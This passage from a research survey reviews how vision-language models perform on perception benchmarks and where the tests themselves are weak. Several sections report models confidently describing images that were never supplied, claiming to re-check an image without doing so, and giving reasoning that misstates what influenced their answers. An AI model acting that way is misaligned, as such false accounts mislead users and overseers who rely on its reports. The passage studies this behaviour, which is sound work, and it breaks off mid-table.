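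Crowding therefore caused much of the difficulty, at least for the better models. Familiarity also mattered. The four models counted the rows and columns of an empty grid correctly only 34% of the time, but their accuracy almost doubled when each cell contained a word. Adding words doesn't change the number of rows or columns, but it makes the grid look like the tables that models often process in documents.

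### The direction of an arrow

In *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can tell which way something faces, which BlindTest does not cover. In one task of their benchmark, V2R-Bench, models had to say which of eight directions an arrow pointed in, while the researchers moved it around the image, rotated it, resized it or changed the background. A model that has the concept in the demanding sense should change its answer only when the arrow is rotated.

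GPT-4o was right 77% to 80% of the time when position, rotation or background varied, and 69.5% when size varied. Guessing would give 12.5%. The other 20 models, all open, did worse. The best of them, Molmo-7B-D, scored 63% to 65%. Molmo's annotators were instructed to describe positions, so its lead over the other open models fits the argument that captions shape what a model learns, though one model is weak evidence.

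Seven open models all identified an arrow's direction more accurately when it was near the edges of the image than in the middle, by one to nine percentage points. Size had a larger effect than position. LLaVA's accuracy fell as the arrow or object shrank, and levelled off at a low value once it filled about a hundredth of the image's area. In an image 336 pixels wide, that is an object about 34 pixels across, or between two and three patches.

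The exact numbers may not be reliable. InternVL-2, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL were trained separately, yet their accuracies in the main results are within 0.6 points of each other on all eight measures. In those results, LLaVA-1.5 scores about 40% on direction when position varies, but it scores only 15% to 18% in the comparison of edges and middle. Some errors of this kind would still leave a gap between GPT-4o and the open models, but they could account for the position effect, which is only one to nine points.

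### Comparisons with children

Assuming that people would score 100% is a poor substitute for testing them, and two benchmarks from 2026 compare models with children. *KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 50 multiple-choice questions for each of ten tasks, such as reading a clock, finding a shape hidden among crossing lines, and following one of several tangled lines to its end. Three children aged six and seven averaged 95.32 out of 100. GPT-5 scored 67.33, Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.51 and GPT-4o 40.05, and none of the 16 open models reached 40.

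The researchers grouped the tasks under six visual abilities, with each task counting toward two of them. GPT-5 came closest to the children on what the researchers call visual memory (82.00 against 96.44) and did worst on tracking (48.00 against 95.78). Tracking was also the weakest ability of the other three closed models. Its three tasks involve following tangled lines, finding hidden shapes, and finding the numbers in a scrambled grid in ascending order. Three children are too small a sample to represent six-year-olds in general, but a gap of 48 points is hard to explain by these three being unusually able.

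BabyVision has a broader human baseline. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Vision*, took its question types from textbooks for children under 12 and tests of visual development. They collected about 4,000 candidate pictures from the internet, discarded those that depended on reading or cultural knowledge, and required two experts to agree on every answer. The test has 388 questions of 22 types, and about two thirds of them have no answer options. Sixteen adults answered an average of 94.1% correctly. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored highest among the models, with 49.7%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 34.4%. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 14.2%.

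The averages combine very different scores on different types of question. Adults correctly answered every question that involved following lines through intersections. Gemini 3 Pro Preview got 83.3% of these right and GPT-5.2 got 55.6%, while several other models got none. On a similar task, connecting items along tangled lines, GPT-5.2 did better than Gemini (31.6% against 13.2%). Adults made no mistakes when counting the blocks in a drawing of a three-dimensional stack, but no model scored above 20.5%. GPT-5.2 and Gemini, however, both scored 67.9% on logical patterns, which required working out a rule from a few examples.

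Twenty children at each of ages 3, 6, 10 and 12 took a shorter test of 20 questions. Most models scored well below the average three-year-old. Only Gemini 3 Pro Preview consistently scored above the three-year-olds, and it was about 20 percentage points, or four questions, behind the six-year-olds. All the children came from one school population, so the age at which a model matches a child is only approximate.

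### Six frontier models in September 2026

These scores are already out of date. Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, compared six current models on 55 benchmarks and combined the results into scores for 34 capabilities. The following five are the most relevant here:

| Model | Counting | Fine-grained discrimination | 2D spatial reasoning | 3D and multiview reasoning | Visual recognition |
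|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.7 | 86.1 | 96.0 | 89.6 | 77.0 |
| Qwen 3.8-Max | 80.3 | 75.6 | 89.1 | 77.0 | 72.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.5 | 69.5 | 84.2 | 66.8 | 69.6 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 76.1 | 77.0 | 82.6 | 77.2 | 72.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.0 | 64.0 | 87.0 | 76.8 | 70.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.6 | 70.0 | 79.3 | 75.2 | 71.5 |
| People | 94.0 | 96.5 | 95.8 | 94.1 | 98.9 |

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model in the comparison, has the highest score of any model in every column. It matches people on 2D spatial reasoning but trails them by about 11 points on counting and 10 on fine-grained discrimination. Its lead over other models is recent, and the next-best model trails it by 9 points on fine-grained discrimination and 12 on 3D reasoning.

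The comparison includes BlindTest, BabyVision, the counting tests PixMo-Count and CountQA, and several tests of spatial reasoning, such as MindCube-Tiny, OmniSpatial and MMSI-Bench. It also includes BLINK, a collection of problems that people solve at a glance; V*Bench, which asks about small details in large images; and VLMsAreBiased, which uses altered versions of familiar pictures. Rasheed and colleagues used some benchmarks whole and only the relevant parts of others. The pooled scores therefore don't show how much the new models have improved on BabyVision alone, for example, and it would be wrong to subtract the 2024 average on BlindTest from the new counting score.

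The human scores come from the benchmarks' own reports, so different people took different tests under different conditions. The 0.2-point difference between GPT-6 Astra and people on 2D spatial reasoning is therefore not meaningful by itself. Still, a tie would have been surprising given only the 2024 results, and "models can't tell left from right" no longer fairly describes the best models.

### Ropes, mazes and tangled loops

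Only two months earlier, the best of six models had solved 10.6% of ActiveVision, a benchmark on which people averaged 96.1%. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) introduced the benchmark, which has 17 tasks that people solve by looking at a picture repeatedly. Some require finding and counting things all over an image, such as the separate loops in a tangle of rope. Others require following something, such as a path through a maze or a rope past a series of labelled points. The rest require comparing shapes in different parts of an image.

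A program draws random curves, shapes and positions, so the correct answer is known exactly. An image generator then turns the drawing into a realistic-looking photograph, such as one of ropes on driftwood or hedges around a maze. This conversion could have introduced errors, such as an extra loop, but it must have preserved nearly all the answers. The three people who took the test saw the same pictures, were graded with the same answer key, and scored 94.1%, 96.5% and 97.6%.

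GPT-5.5 scored best, answering 9 of 85 questions correctly. Gemini 3.5 Flash got 7, Gemini 3.1 Pro 5, Claude Opus 4.7 4, Claude Fable 5 3 and Claude Opus 4.8 2. With so few questions, the order of the models is unreliable (the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.5 runs from about 6% to 19%), but all of them clearly fell far short of 96%. With its reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 answered two questions correctly, the same number as when the researchers left out the pictures.

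The wrong answers follow a few patterns. In counting tasks, the models undercounted by more when there was more to count. In two tasks that require finding differences between panels, GPT-5.5 at medium effort or higher reported no differences for nearly every picture. It missed every real difference and reported no false ones. In three tasks that require listing a sequence of labels or regions along a curve, the models usually made a mistake within the first two steps, and none of them got a sequence completely right in 18 runs.

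### How one model can score 79% and 3.5%

GPT-6 Astra came out after Zhang and colleagues ran their test, so its score on ActiveVision could be considerably higher. But progress between July and September cannot explain most of the contrast, and the tasks themselves must account for much of it, because two models with scores on both sets of tests also show a large gap. Claude Fable 5 scored 79.3 on 2D spatial reasoning and 69.6 on counting in the September comparison, but 3.5% on ActiveVision. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.2 and 78.5 in the same comparison, but 5.9% on ActiveVision.

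A simple question about position, such as whether a cup is to the left of a plate, concerns two objects and one relation. The visual tokens can encode both positions before the question appears, and the decoder has to compare them only once. Following a rope takes many dependent steps. The decoder has to find the right strand, follow it to a crossing, identify the same strand on the other side and repeat, and a mistake at any crossing can make the answer wrong. A good description of the picture doesn't help much. Zhang and colleagues point out that 20 scattered dots have 190 pairwise spatial relations, far more than anyone would put into a caption.

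ActiveVision's scoring adds to the contrast because it gives no credit for a count that is off by one or a sequence with one wrong label. Under this rule, a model that nearly has the skill can still score low. For example, a model that took each step of a six-step route correctly 90% of the time would complete only 53% of such routes, since $0.9^6 \approx 0.53$. The tested models do not seem to be this close, because their sequences usually went wrong at the start, whereas most of such a model's failures would come later in the route.

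Some results in the September comparison look more like those of ActiveVision. On microscope images of tissue, the best model scored 23.8, against 57.1 for a specialized program and 82.0 for people. In the examples that Rasheed and colleagues examined, models could find the cell nuclei but had trouble telling one type from another. Telling them apart takes training that most people don't have, but the models' difficulty fits the researchers' general conclusion that current models are better at interpreting what a picture contains than at measuring or reproducing it precisely. The results on reconstructing a scene in three dimensions also fit this conclusion, with the best model making about 2.3 times the error of a specialized program.

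### More reasoning, pointing and code

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which might give the decoder more chances to use the visual tokens. On BlindTest, this did not help either of two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 72.75% without extended reasoning and 71.59% with it, and QVQ, an open reasoning model, scored almost 12 points lower than its non-reasoning counterpart. On BabyVision, the reasoning version of the largest Qwen3-VL model scored 22.2%, and the non-reasoning version scored 19.5%.

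Newer models gain more from extra reasoning on some tasks. Rasheed and colleagues found that greater reasoning effort brought GPT-6 Astra to the reference level on 2D spatial reasoning. The gains were smaller where the model was already strong, and the highest settings sometimes cost up to 13 times as much as the lowest for little improvement. On ActiveVision, GPT-5.5's score rose from 2.4% to 10.6% as its cost per question increased nearly a hundredfold, while Claude Fable 5's score did not improve at 31 times the cost.

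Tools have a larger effect. GPT-6 Astra, for example, counted better when tools let it point to each object and then count the points. Rasheed and colleagues reported that such gains added only 4% to 20% overhead. On ActiveVision, Zhang and colleagues let three models write and run their own image-processing programs. GPT-5.5's score rose from 10.6% to 37.6%, Claude Opus 4.8's from 2.4% to 24.7%, and Claude Fable 5's from 3.5% to 50.6%. The models took 12 to 15 minutes per question, while people took about half a minute without tools.

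Programs helped most with comparing shapes, where a model can cut out one shape and measure how well it matches the others. They helped much less with following lines. Of the 25 line-following questions, GPT-5.5 solved one, Claude Opus 4.8 solved three and Claude Fable 5 solved ten. None of the models solved any of the tangled-loop questions.

One of GPT-5.5's mistakes shows how the programs fail. The question was how many enclosed regions a network of lines contained, and the model used a formula of Euler's. For a connected network without crossings, the number is

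$$F = E - V + 1,$$

where $E$ is the number of line segments and $V$ the number of points where they meet. The picture had 77 segments and 68 points, which gives 10. But the lines ran across cobblestones, and the program confused some of them with the cracks between the stones. It found only 67 segments and 56 points, so the model calculated 12. The formula was right, and a person who looked at the program's marked-up picture could have seen that it had missed part of the network. In another case, a program mistook a shadow on a hedge for a gap, and the model accepted a route through it.

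### What a correct answer leaves open

A model can reach a correct answer in ways that have little to do with human vision, and tools make this easier to see. Pointing at objects one by one is close to how people count a crowd, and it requires the model to tell the objects apart. Cropping sends an enlarged part of the picture through the encoder again, so a small arrow covers more patches. If a model succeeds only after cropping, its encoder can probably represent the detail, but not at the original size. A program that compares pixel values can bypass the encoder almost entirely. When Claude Fable 5 solves a shape-matching question this way, we learn that it can choose a suitable method, but little about whether its visual features distinguish the shapes.

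Correct answers without tools can be misleading too. Gemini 1.5 Pro did well on pictures of five overlapping circles, so a test using only those pictures would have wrongly suggested that it could count overlapping circles. GPT-5.5 was right about every pair of identical panels in ActiveVision because it almost never reported a difference. In both cases, researchers discovered the problem by changing the relevant detail and seeing that the answer stayed the same. Many benchmarks, including most of those with high scores, don't include paired pictures that differ in the relevant detail.

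### What a wrong answer leaves open

Researchers have offered at least four explanations for errors in following lines. Wang and colleagues suspect the encoder, because cutting an image into patches may break up continuous lines. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues suspect that the errors arise because the encoder extracts features before it receives any information about the question. Chen and colleagues blame the conversion of shapes into words, which loses detail that people would keep by comparing the shapes directly. Zhang and colleagues argue that models don't return to the image as they reason. The first explanation suggests a representation failure and the last a utilization failure, but either would lead a model to follow the wrong line.

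An experiment by Chen and colleagues indirectly tests their explanation. If putting shapes into words were the main obstacle, a model that could draw its answer should do better. They adapted 280 of their questions for three image generators, which had to mark the solution on the picture. The best generator got 18.3% right, and none solved a single maze. The result doesn't refute the explanation, because the generators were different models from the ones that answered in words, and drawing a precise line is a separate skill. But it makes it less likely that putting shapes into words is the only problem.

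Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues came closer to separating the encoder's effects from the decoder's, without examining model internals, by comparing two sizes of LLaVA-OneVision. Both use the same type of 400-million-parameter encoder, but their language decoders have 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. The larger model was much better at naming the circled letter and at counting shapes that the researchers had moved apart, which suggests that the smaller decoder was failing to use information it had received. But the two encoders were trained further with different decoders, so their weights probably differ, and training with the larger decoder may have improved its encoder more. Linear probes on two small open models give more direct evidence that decoders fail to use encoded information in the two-circle and line-intersection tasks.

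## Descriptions checked against the image, and with no image

The behavioral tests fixed in advance which detail the model had to get right. But a model describing a photograph can leave out which way the dog faces, and the description will be correct whether or not the visual tokens encode the direction. A low error rate in descriptions therefore reflects accuracy only on the details the model included.

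Scoring methods can make the test even easier. Many compare a description with a reference text and average over everything in the description. If a description makes forty statements and only the dog's direction is wrong, it scores 97.5%.

### Scoring captions fact by fact

Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *PerceptionRubrics*, tried to make captioning a harder test. They chose 1,038 crowded images, including natural scenes, web pages, tables and scientific diagrams, and attached about ten true-or-false checks to each. About four per image are "Must-Right" checks, for essential facts that a description has to contain. The other six or so, the "Easy-Wrong" checks, cover details that models had often omitted or got wrong. A language model reads the description and decides whether it passes each check. The score is

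$$S = G\cdot\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i,$$

where $e_i$ is 1 if the description passes the $i$-th of $k$ Easy-Wrong checks and 0 otherwise. $G$ is 1 if it passes every Must-Right check and 0 if it fails even one. A description that passes all four Must-Right checks and three of six Easy-Wrong checks scores 50%. One that passes three of the four and all six of the others scores zero.

Wei and colleagues tested 25 models. These are the scores of seven, in percent, overall and for the natural scenes and the screenshots of user interfaces:

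| Model | All images | Natural scenes | User interfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-2.0-Lite | 70.1 | 79.2 | 59.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.9 | 78.9 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.0 | 74.9 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3.5 (397B) | 61.6 | 68.5 | 54.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.8 | 60.4 | 62.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.2 | 57.8 | 59.5 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 12.6 | 23.9 | 7.0 |

GPT-4o could have scored this low even if most of what it wrote was true. Suppose a model gets each fact right 70% of the time, independently of the others. It passes all four Must-Right checks with probability $0.7^4 \approx 0.24$, and if it then passes half of the Easy-Wrong checks, it scores 12%. Wei and colleagues found that models passed most individual checks but passed all of an image's Must-Right checks much less often. The gap was smaller for stronger models.

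GPT-4o already wrote fluent English in 2024, but the best models of 2026 score more than five times as high. Hardly anyone could have predicted that difference in scores from the models' prose alone.

The scores are limited as evidence about vision because a description fails a check whether it gets a detail wrong or leaves it out. People leave things out too, especially when they describe a crowded web page, so a score of 70% does not mean that the model is 30 points below human performance.

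The checks also depend on other models. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Seed-1.8 wrote the reference descriptions, which average 770 words, by ranking and rewriting each other's drafts. Wei and colleagues discarded every image on which the three disagreed and had people verify the rest, which probably removed some of the pictures that are hardest for models. This process may also favor the Gemini and Seed families, which take the top places, although GPT-5.2's successors got no obvious benefit. The choice of judge matters less. When GPT-5.5 replaced the open model GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, scores for three models rose by about six points and their order stayed the same.

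### Right descriptions with wrong answers

If fluent descriptions hide gaps in a model's visual information, the model should do worse when asked about a specific detail. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Difficult Task Yes but Simple Task No*, found that it does, but the reason counts against the idea that the information is missing.

Their benchmark, LazyBench, has 101 images. They looked for pairs of images with CLIP cosines between 0.96 and 0.99, wrote yes/no questions about visible differences, and kept questions that GPT-4V got wrong. For each image they then added a multiple-choice question, a short-answer question and a description request, all about the same detail. One image shows a motorcycle racer in a sleeveless suit. The yes/no question asks whether the suit has long sleeves, and the description request asks what he is wearing on his upper body.

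GPT-4o answered 60.4% of the yes/no questions correctly but gave a correct description 84.2% of the time. It described the relevant detail correctly for 30 of the 40 yes/no questions it got wrong. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 50.5% on the yes/no questions and 76.2% on descriptions, and Claude 3 Opus scored 34.7% and 59.3%. Zhao and colleagues call this pattern "laziness", though the results can be explained without a lack of effort.

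Part of the gap comes from the study's design. GPT-4V scored 28.7% on the yes/no questions largely because they were chosen from ones it had already failed. The correct yes/no answer is also always "no", so a model that tends to answer "yes" does badly. Zhao and colleagues left out the smaller LLaVA-1.5 because it answered "yes" to nearly every question. On multiple-choice questions, which don't have this problem, GPT-4o scored only six points lower than on descriptions, and the larger LLaVA-1.5 scored slightly higher than on descriptions (52.5% against 48.5%).

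A check on ordinary questions, which avoids the selection, used 1,000 yes/no questions from the older benchmark VQA-v2. The larger LLaVA-1.5 got 192 wrong, and in 79 of these cases (41%) it then described the relevant detail correctly. GPT-4o wrote the description requests and judged the results. Some requests barely differ from the original question, such as "describe if the cat is really wearing a necktie", so part of the effect may simply be sensitivity to wording.

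In all these cases the information reached the decoder, which used it in a description but failed to use it in a one-word answer. Many of the correct descriptions probably didn't come from the language prior. Motorcycle racers normally wear long sleeves, for example, so a decoder that relied on expectation would have described long sleeves. For these items, then, the decoder is not creating an appearance of concepts that the visual features don't support. The errors are utilization failures, so the model still lacks a shared concept in the demanding sense.

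Zhao and colleagues asked for the description first and the yes/no answer immediately afterwards. GPT-4o's yes/no score rose from 60.4% to 71.3% and GPT-4V's from 28.7% to 52.5%. Across five models, this corrected 36% to 44% of the errors where the model had also given a correct description. In the remaining cases, the model described the thing in question and still gave the wrong answer, although the new description may not always have been right.

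*Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) reports the reverse, giving the example of a model that mentions a dining table and a potted plant in a long caption, then correctly answers "No" when asked whether the image contains either. The two findings are compatible because a long caption gives the language prior many chances to add objects that usually go with the scene, while LazyBench asks for a description of one named thing. A yes/no question can also suggest a false answer, so neither format reliably shows what the model has encoded.

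The models in LazyBench are old, and the closest recent tests use small or specially trained ones. *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* (2026) shows Qwen2.5-VL-3B a street scene with fewer people than cars. The model correctly answers "No" when asked whether there are more people, then says that the number of people is "greater" when asked to choose between greater and less. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tests where such a contradiction arises. A model fine-tuned for the paper's tasks, which use pictures of blocks, had to give counts and answer a question that follows from them. It answered that question almost perfectly when given its own correct counts as text, but often contradicted those counts when answering directly from the picture, so it did not reliably combine counting with reasoning. It is unclear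 whether the best current models still describe a detail correctly and then get a simple question about it wrong.

### Questions sent without their images

The language prior's contribution to a description is easiest to see when the model is given no image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images without supplying the images. They call an answer a "mirage" when it describes the missing image as if it were there, with no sign of doubt.

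Their test set, Phantom-0, has 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories, including radiology, road scenes and art. A typical question is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The researchers give the model each question without an image and don't mention that it is missing. GPT-5 then classifies each answer as a mirage unless it mentions the missing image or expresses uncertainty. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and their variants produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added a common evaluation instruction to base all statements on the visual evidence, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models.

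The grading rule slightly favors the thesis, because a confident answer from general knowledge would count even if it described nothing visual. But the published answers are full of visual detail. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas license plate number, BYR 3342, and reported 98 people in a crowd. When asked to name the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and cited the glomeruli, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle and cited its branching fibers. When asked which celestial object an image showed, one model described Saturn's rings, another the polar ice cap of Mars, and a third the dark plains of the Moon.

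Gemini 3 Pro showed a bias toward disease when asked to diagnose medical images that did not exist. The researchers asked for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five missing images: a chest X-ray, a brain scan, an electrocardiogram, a tissue sample and a photograph of a mole. "Normal" was among the most frequent answers, but the model named diseases more often overall, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. It might have learned this bias from medical writing, since published cases are mostly about people who are ill. The prompt also pushed the model to answer by falsely stating that there was one attachment and asking for a final diagnosis.

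Asadi and colleagues found that the companies' chat apps detected missing images more often than the same models did through the programming interface. Adding the false statement about an attachment raised the apps' mirage rates to similar levels. A failed upload could have the same effect if the software around the model still reports an attachment.

The mirage results show that models can write fluent, specific descriptions without an image, so neither fluency nor specific detail shows that visual features contributed to a description. If a model describes branching fibers and striations on a slide, we can't infer that there was a slide, as we could if a person described them.

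Training can teach a model to notice when an image is blank or wrong. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tested a training method on ten base models, in 15 configurations. The researchers showed the models blank or wrong images and measured how often they answered as if the evidence were there. Training reduced the rate from between 45% and 88% to between 3% and 18%. Mirages from blank images disappeared, and most of the remaining ones came from wrong images of the right kind, such as another patient's scan. However, the trained models sometimes refused to answer when the image was fine. The training changed only small added parts of the language model, so the decoder must already have been receiving signs that an image was blank without using them.

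### The mirage score and its floor

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six established benchmarks with the images left out. For each model and benchmark they computed

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}}.$$

Without images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy on average. This share ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end.

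These percentages should be compared with the scores that guessing alone would produce. On questions with four options, a model that gets 70% right with images and guesses without them has a mirage score of $0.25/0.70 \approx 0.36$. On yes/no questions, the same model's score would be $0.50/0.70 \approx 0.71$. The researchers used only yes/no questions from VQA-RAD, a radiology test and one of the six benchmarks, so a high mirage score there means little.

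For three of the benchmarks, the study gives the number of questions that three of its models answered correctly without images. The following figures for two of them, in percent, come from those counts:

| Benchmark (options) | Model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Floor from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (4) | GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 63 | 33 |
| MMMU-Pro (4) | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 55 | 31 |
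| MedXpertQA-MM (5) | GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 67 | 31 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (5) | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 49 | 26 |
| MicroVQA (5) | GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 71 | 33 |
| MicroVQA (5) | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 47 | 29 |

All six results without images are well above guessing, so many answers can be inferred from the text of the questions. But the effect is smaller after subtracting the score expected from guessing. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 scores 51 points above guessing with images and 22.9 points above it without them, so it keeps 45% of its score without images, rather than 63% before the subtraction.

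Gemini 3 Pro's scores in the table average 50%. To reach an overall average of 70%, it would need about 90% on the other three benchmarks, which is possible because VQA-RAD has a high floor. The counts contradict the study's claim that every model's accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them. On MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points with them, and on MicroVQA its gain was also larger than its score without images. The counts may come from separate runs, but even then the claim would not be robust.

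### Why telling a model to guess lowers its score

Benchmark designers often look for questions that don't need the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with simply leaving the image out. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks when told to guess. Without that instruction, it did better in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two.

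Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model reasons cautiously from the question when told to guess, but also exploits unidentified patterns in the benchmark when left to assume there is an image. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images rose when the prompt included the benchmark's name, which fits the second part of this explanation and suggests that some of the patterns come from training on published test questions. The comparison between the two conditions is imperfect because the guessing prompt also asked the model to justify its choice from its knowledge. Asadi and colleagues state that they have not identified the internal mechanism. Whatever it is, a benchmark that passed the usual guessing check can still contain many questions that models answer from text.

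The researchers showed how well a text-only model can do using such patterns. They trained a three-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays. On the benchmark's private test set, it beat every frontier model in the comparison and the radiologists' average by more than 10%. It also wrote explanations in the style of a radiologist's findings, and the researchers could not tell some of these from the reference explanations.

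The result discredits ReXVQA as a test of vision. We can conclude much less from it about radiologists, who, unlike the small model, had not studied 100,000 of the benchmark's questions. The small model also has no vision encoder, so its success isn't evidence of how models with vision encoders use them.

### Answering without an image and ignoring an image

A model that can answer half of a benchmark's questions from the text alone could still use the image for every question when images are provided. Its mirage score would be high only because the text and the image often support the same answer. Such a score measures how far a benchmark can be answered without vision. The study explicitly does not claim that models never use images.

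Their data contain good evidence that models do use images. To make benchmarks fairer, they removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without its image, which left 428 of the 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro. Luck accounts for much of this reduction, since if three models guessed at random, at least one would be right on 58% of four-option questions ($1-0.75^3$). With the images, the three models correctly answered 67% to 73% of the remaining questions, all of which they had got wrong without them.

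Results on the microscopy benchmark MicroVQA were very different. On the 240 questions left after the same procedure, the three models scored 15% to 23% with images, while guessing would give 20%. All three had answered these questions wrongly from the text alone, so they would score about this badly if they mostly kept relying on the text when they had the image. The same models therefore seem to depend on the image in college-level exam questions but to get little from it in microscopy, where they may lack the visual distinctions that the questions need.

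Altered versions of familiar pictures test the balance between image and prior more directly, because the two then call for different answers.

### Can mirages occur with the image present?

A model that can answer questions about an image it wasn't given might also answer without using an image it was given. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of this inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. They generated one response to each question with the image and another without it. If both responses gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the response with the image as mirage-like. If the model said it couldn't answer without the image, they labelled the response with the image as normal. To keep the topic from revealing the label, they paired responses to slightly different wordings of the same question about the same image.

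Linear probes on the decoder's vectors distinguished the two kinds of response with 57% to 75% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. A classifier that used only the words of the responses reached 45% to 67%, so the probes detected some difference beyond vocabulary, but not much.

Another probe, trained on the difference between the vectors with and without the image, reached 71% to 97%. This result is less informative than it looks because the label depends on how similar the two responses are, and the vectors come partly from the text of those responses. When the texts are nearly the same, the vectors will tend to be similar too, whatever role the image played.

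The labels are the experiment's weak point. A model that examines a photograph and reports a brown dog on grass may give the same answer as one that guessed, and its response would then be labeled mirage-like. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are heuristic and their results correlational.

They also propose that mirages come in two forms. In one, the model answers from the text of the question without forming any visual content. In the other, it forms something like a false image internally and answers from that. Their main evidence is that probes worked best on VQA-RAD, where the questions reveal little about the answers. Nearly all of its mirage-like responses (2,909 of 2,969) were to questions that a model classified as impossible to answer without the image, compared with 1,139 of 1,975 in MMMU-Pro. This shows that models give mirage-like answers even when the text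 doesn't determine the answer, but not that they form a false image, and the researchers offer the distinction as a hypothesis. VQA-RAD also includes yes/no questions, on which two responses will often match by chance.

### Claims to have looked again

Reasoning models often write something like "let me check the image again" before answering. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, changed the image at that point to test whether the models then check it.

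The researchers made 800 pairs of similar images, mostly diagrams, charts and exam figures, in which one edited detail changes the correct answer. The model first reasoned about one image. The researchers then added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to its reasoning, swapped in the other image, and let the model continue. A model that checked the image would find that it no longer matched the earlier reasoning.

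Most of the time, the models continued as if the image had not changed. The largest reasoning model, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, answered 88.8% of the questions correctly when it started with the second image, but only 34.1% after a swap. The version without extended reasoning fell less, from 81.1% to 61.3%. When Shi and colleagues also swapped images at points where the models had written such a sentence on their own, the large reasoning model did about as badly (35.3%).

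The models could answer questions about the new image in isolation, so it was not too hard for them. The image also remained accessible after the long text. When a separate user message told Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking to check the image again, with all the earlier reasoning still in place, the model recovered to 85.4%. Attention to the visual tokens rose about twice as much after the user's message as after the model's own sentence. In a smaller reasoning model, doubling the attention weights on the image raised post-swap accuracy from 36.6% to 54.8%. The decoder therefore had the second image in a usable form but relied mostly on its own text.

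Accuracy after an image swap fell steadily as the researchers kept more of the model's earlier reasoning. The test is artificial, since images don't normally change in the middle of a response, and a model that has read an image correctly loses nothing by relying on its earlier reasoning. But if that reasoning contains a mistake, a sentence announcing a second look may give the reader confidence without giving the model a chance to correct itself. This may partly explain why longer reasoning helped some models so little on BlindTest and BabyVision.

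Closed models don't allow such a swap, so all 15 models in the experiment were open. Tartaglini, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Heart Means Recursion*, used a different method to compare what three frontier models said with what they did. They added a picture of a simple colored symbol to a programming problem that has two equally good solutions, one recursive (the program calls itself) and one iterative (it uses a loop). Without a picture, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 always chose iteration. With a red heart, both chose recursion every time. Images of random noise had no such effect on them, and a written description of a symbol usually had little, so the models were responding to the picture itself.

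In the cases where Tartaglini and colleagues counted a symbol as having influenced Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71.5% of the model's reasoning texts described the symbol as irrelevant. That figure is probably too high, because they counted a symbol as influential if it shifted the share of recursive solutions by at least ten percentage points, with only 20 solutions per symbol. Gemini chose recursion 40% of the time without any picture, and at that rate about half of all symbols with no effect would pass the threshold by chance. GPT-5.4 tended to make the opposite mistake. When a symbol had no effect, 74.7% of the model's reasoning texts described one.

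The researchers also asked the three models directly whether each symbol stood for recursion or iteration. The answers correlated only weakly with the symbols' actual effects (0.22 to 0.31). For the models, a heart worked as a hint to write a recursive program, which few people would expect and the models' explanations of the symbols would not have revealed.

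## What happens when names or prior knowledge do not help

Anyone who knows what a puma is can say how many legs it has without counting them. So a model that answers "four" for an ordinary photograph may have used the image or only its language prior. To tell which, researchers alter the picture so that the familiar answer is wrong, or use things that have no familiar name.

### A puma with five legs

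In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had an image generator draw a realistic puma from the side and then add a fifth leg in the middle of its body. They checked by eye that all five legs were clearly visible, then asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini how many legs the animal had. All five models answered "four", as they had for the unaltered puma, and all five answered "yes" when asked whether the edited puma was an animal with four legs.

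The researchers made 91 such animals and altered six other kinds of picture. These are the averages for the five models, in percent:

| Subject | Change | Correct answers | Familiar but wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One leg added | 2.1 | 94.1 |
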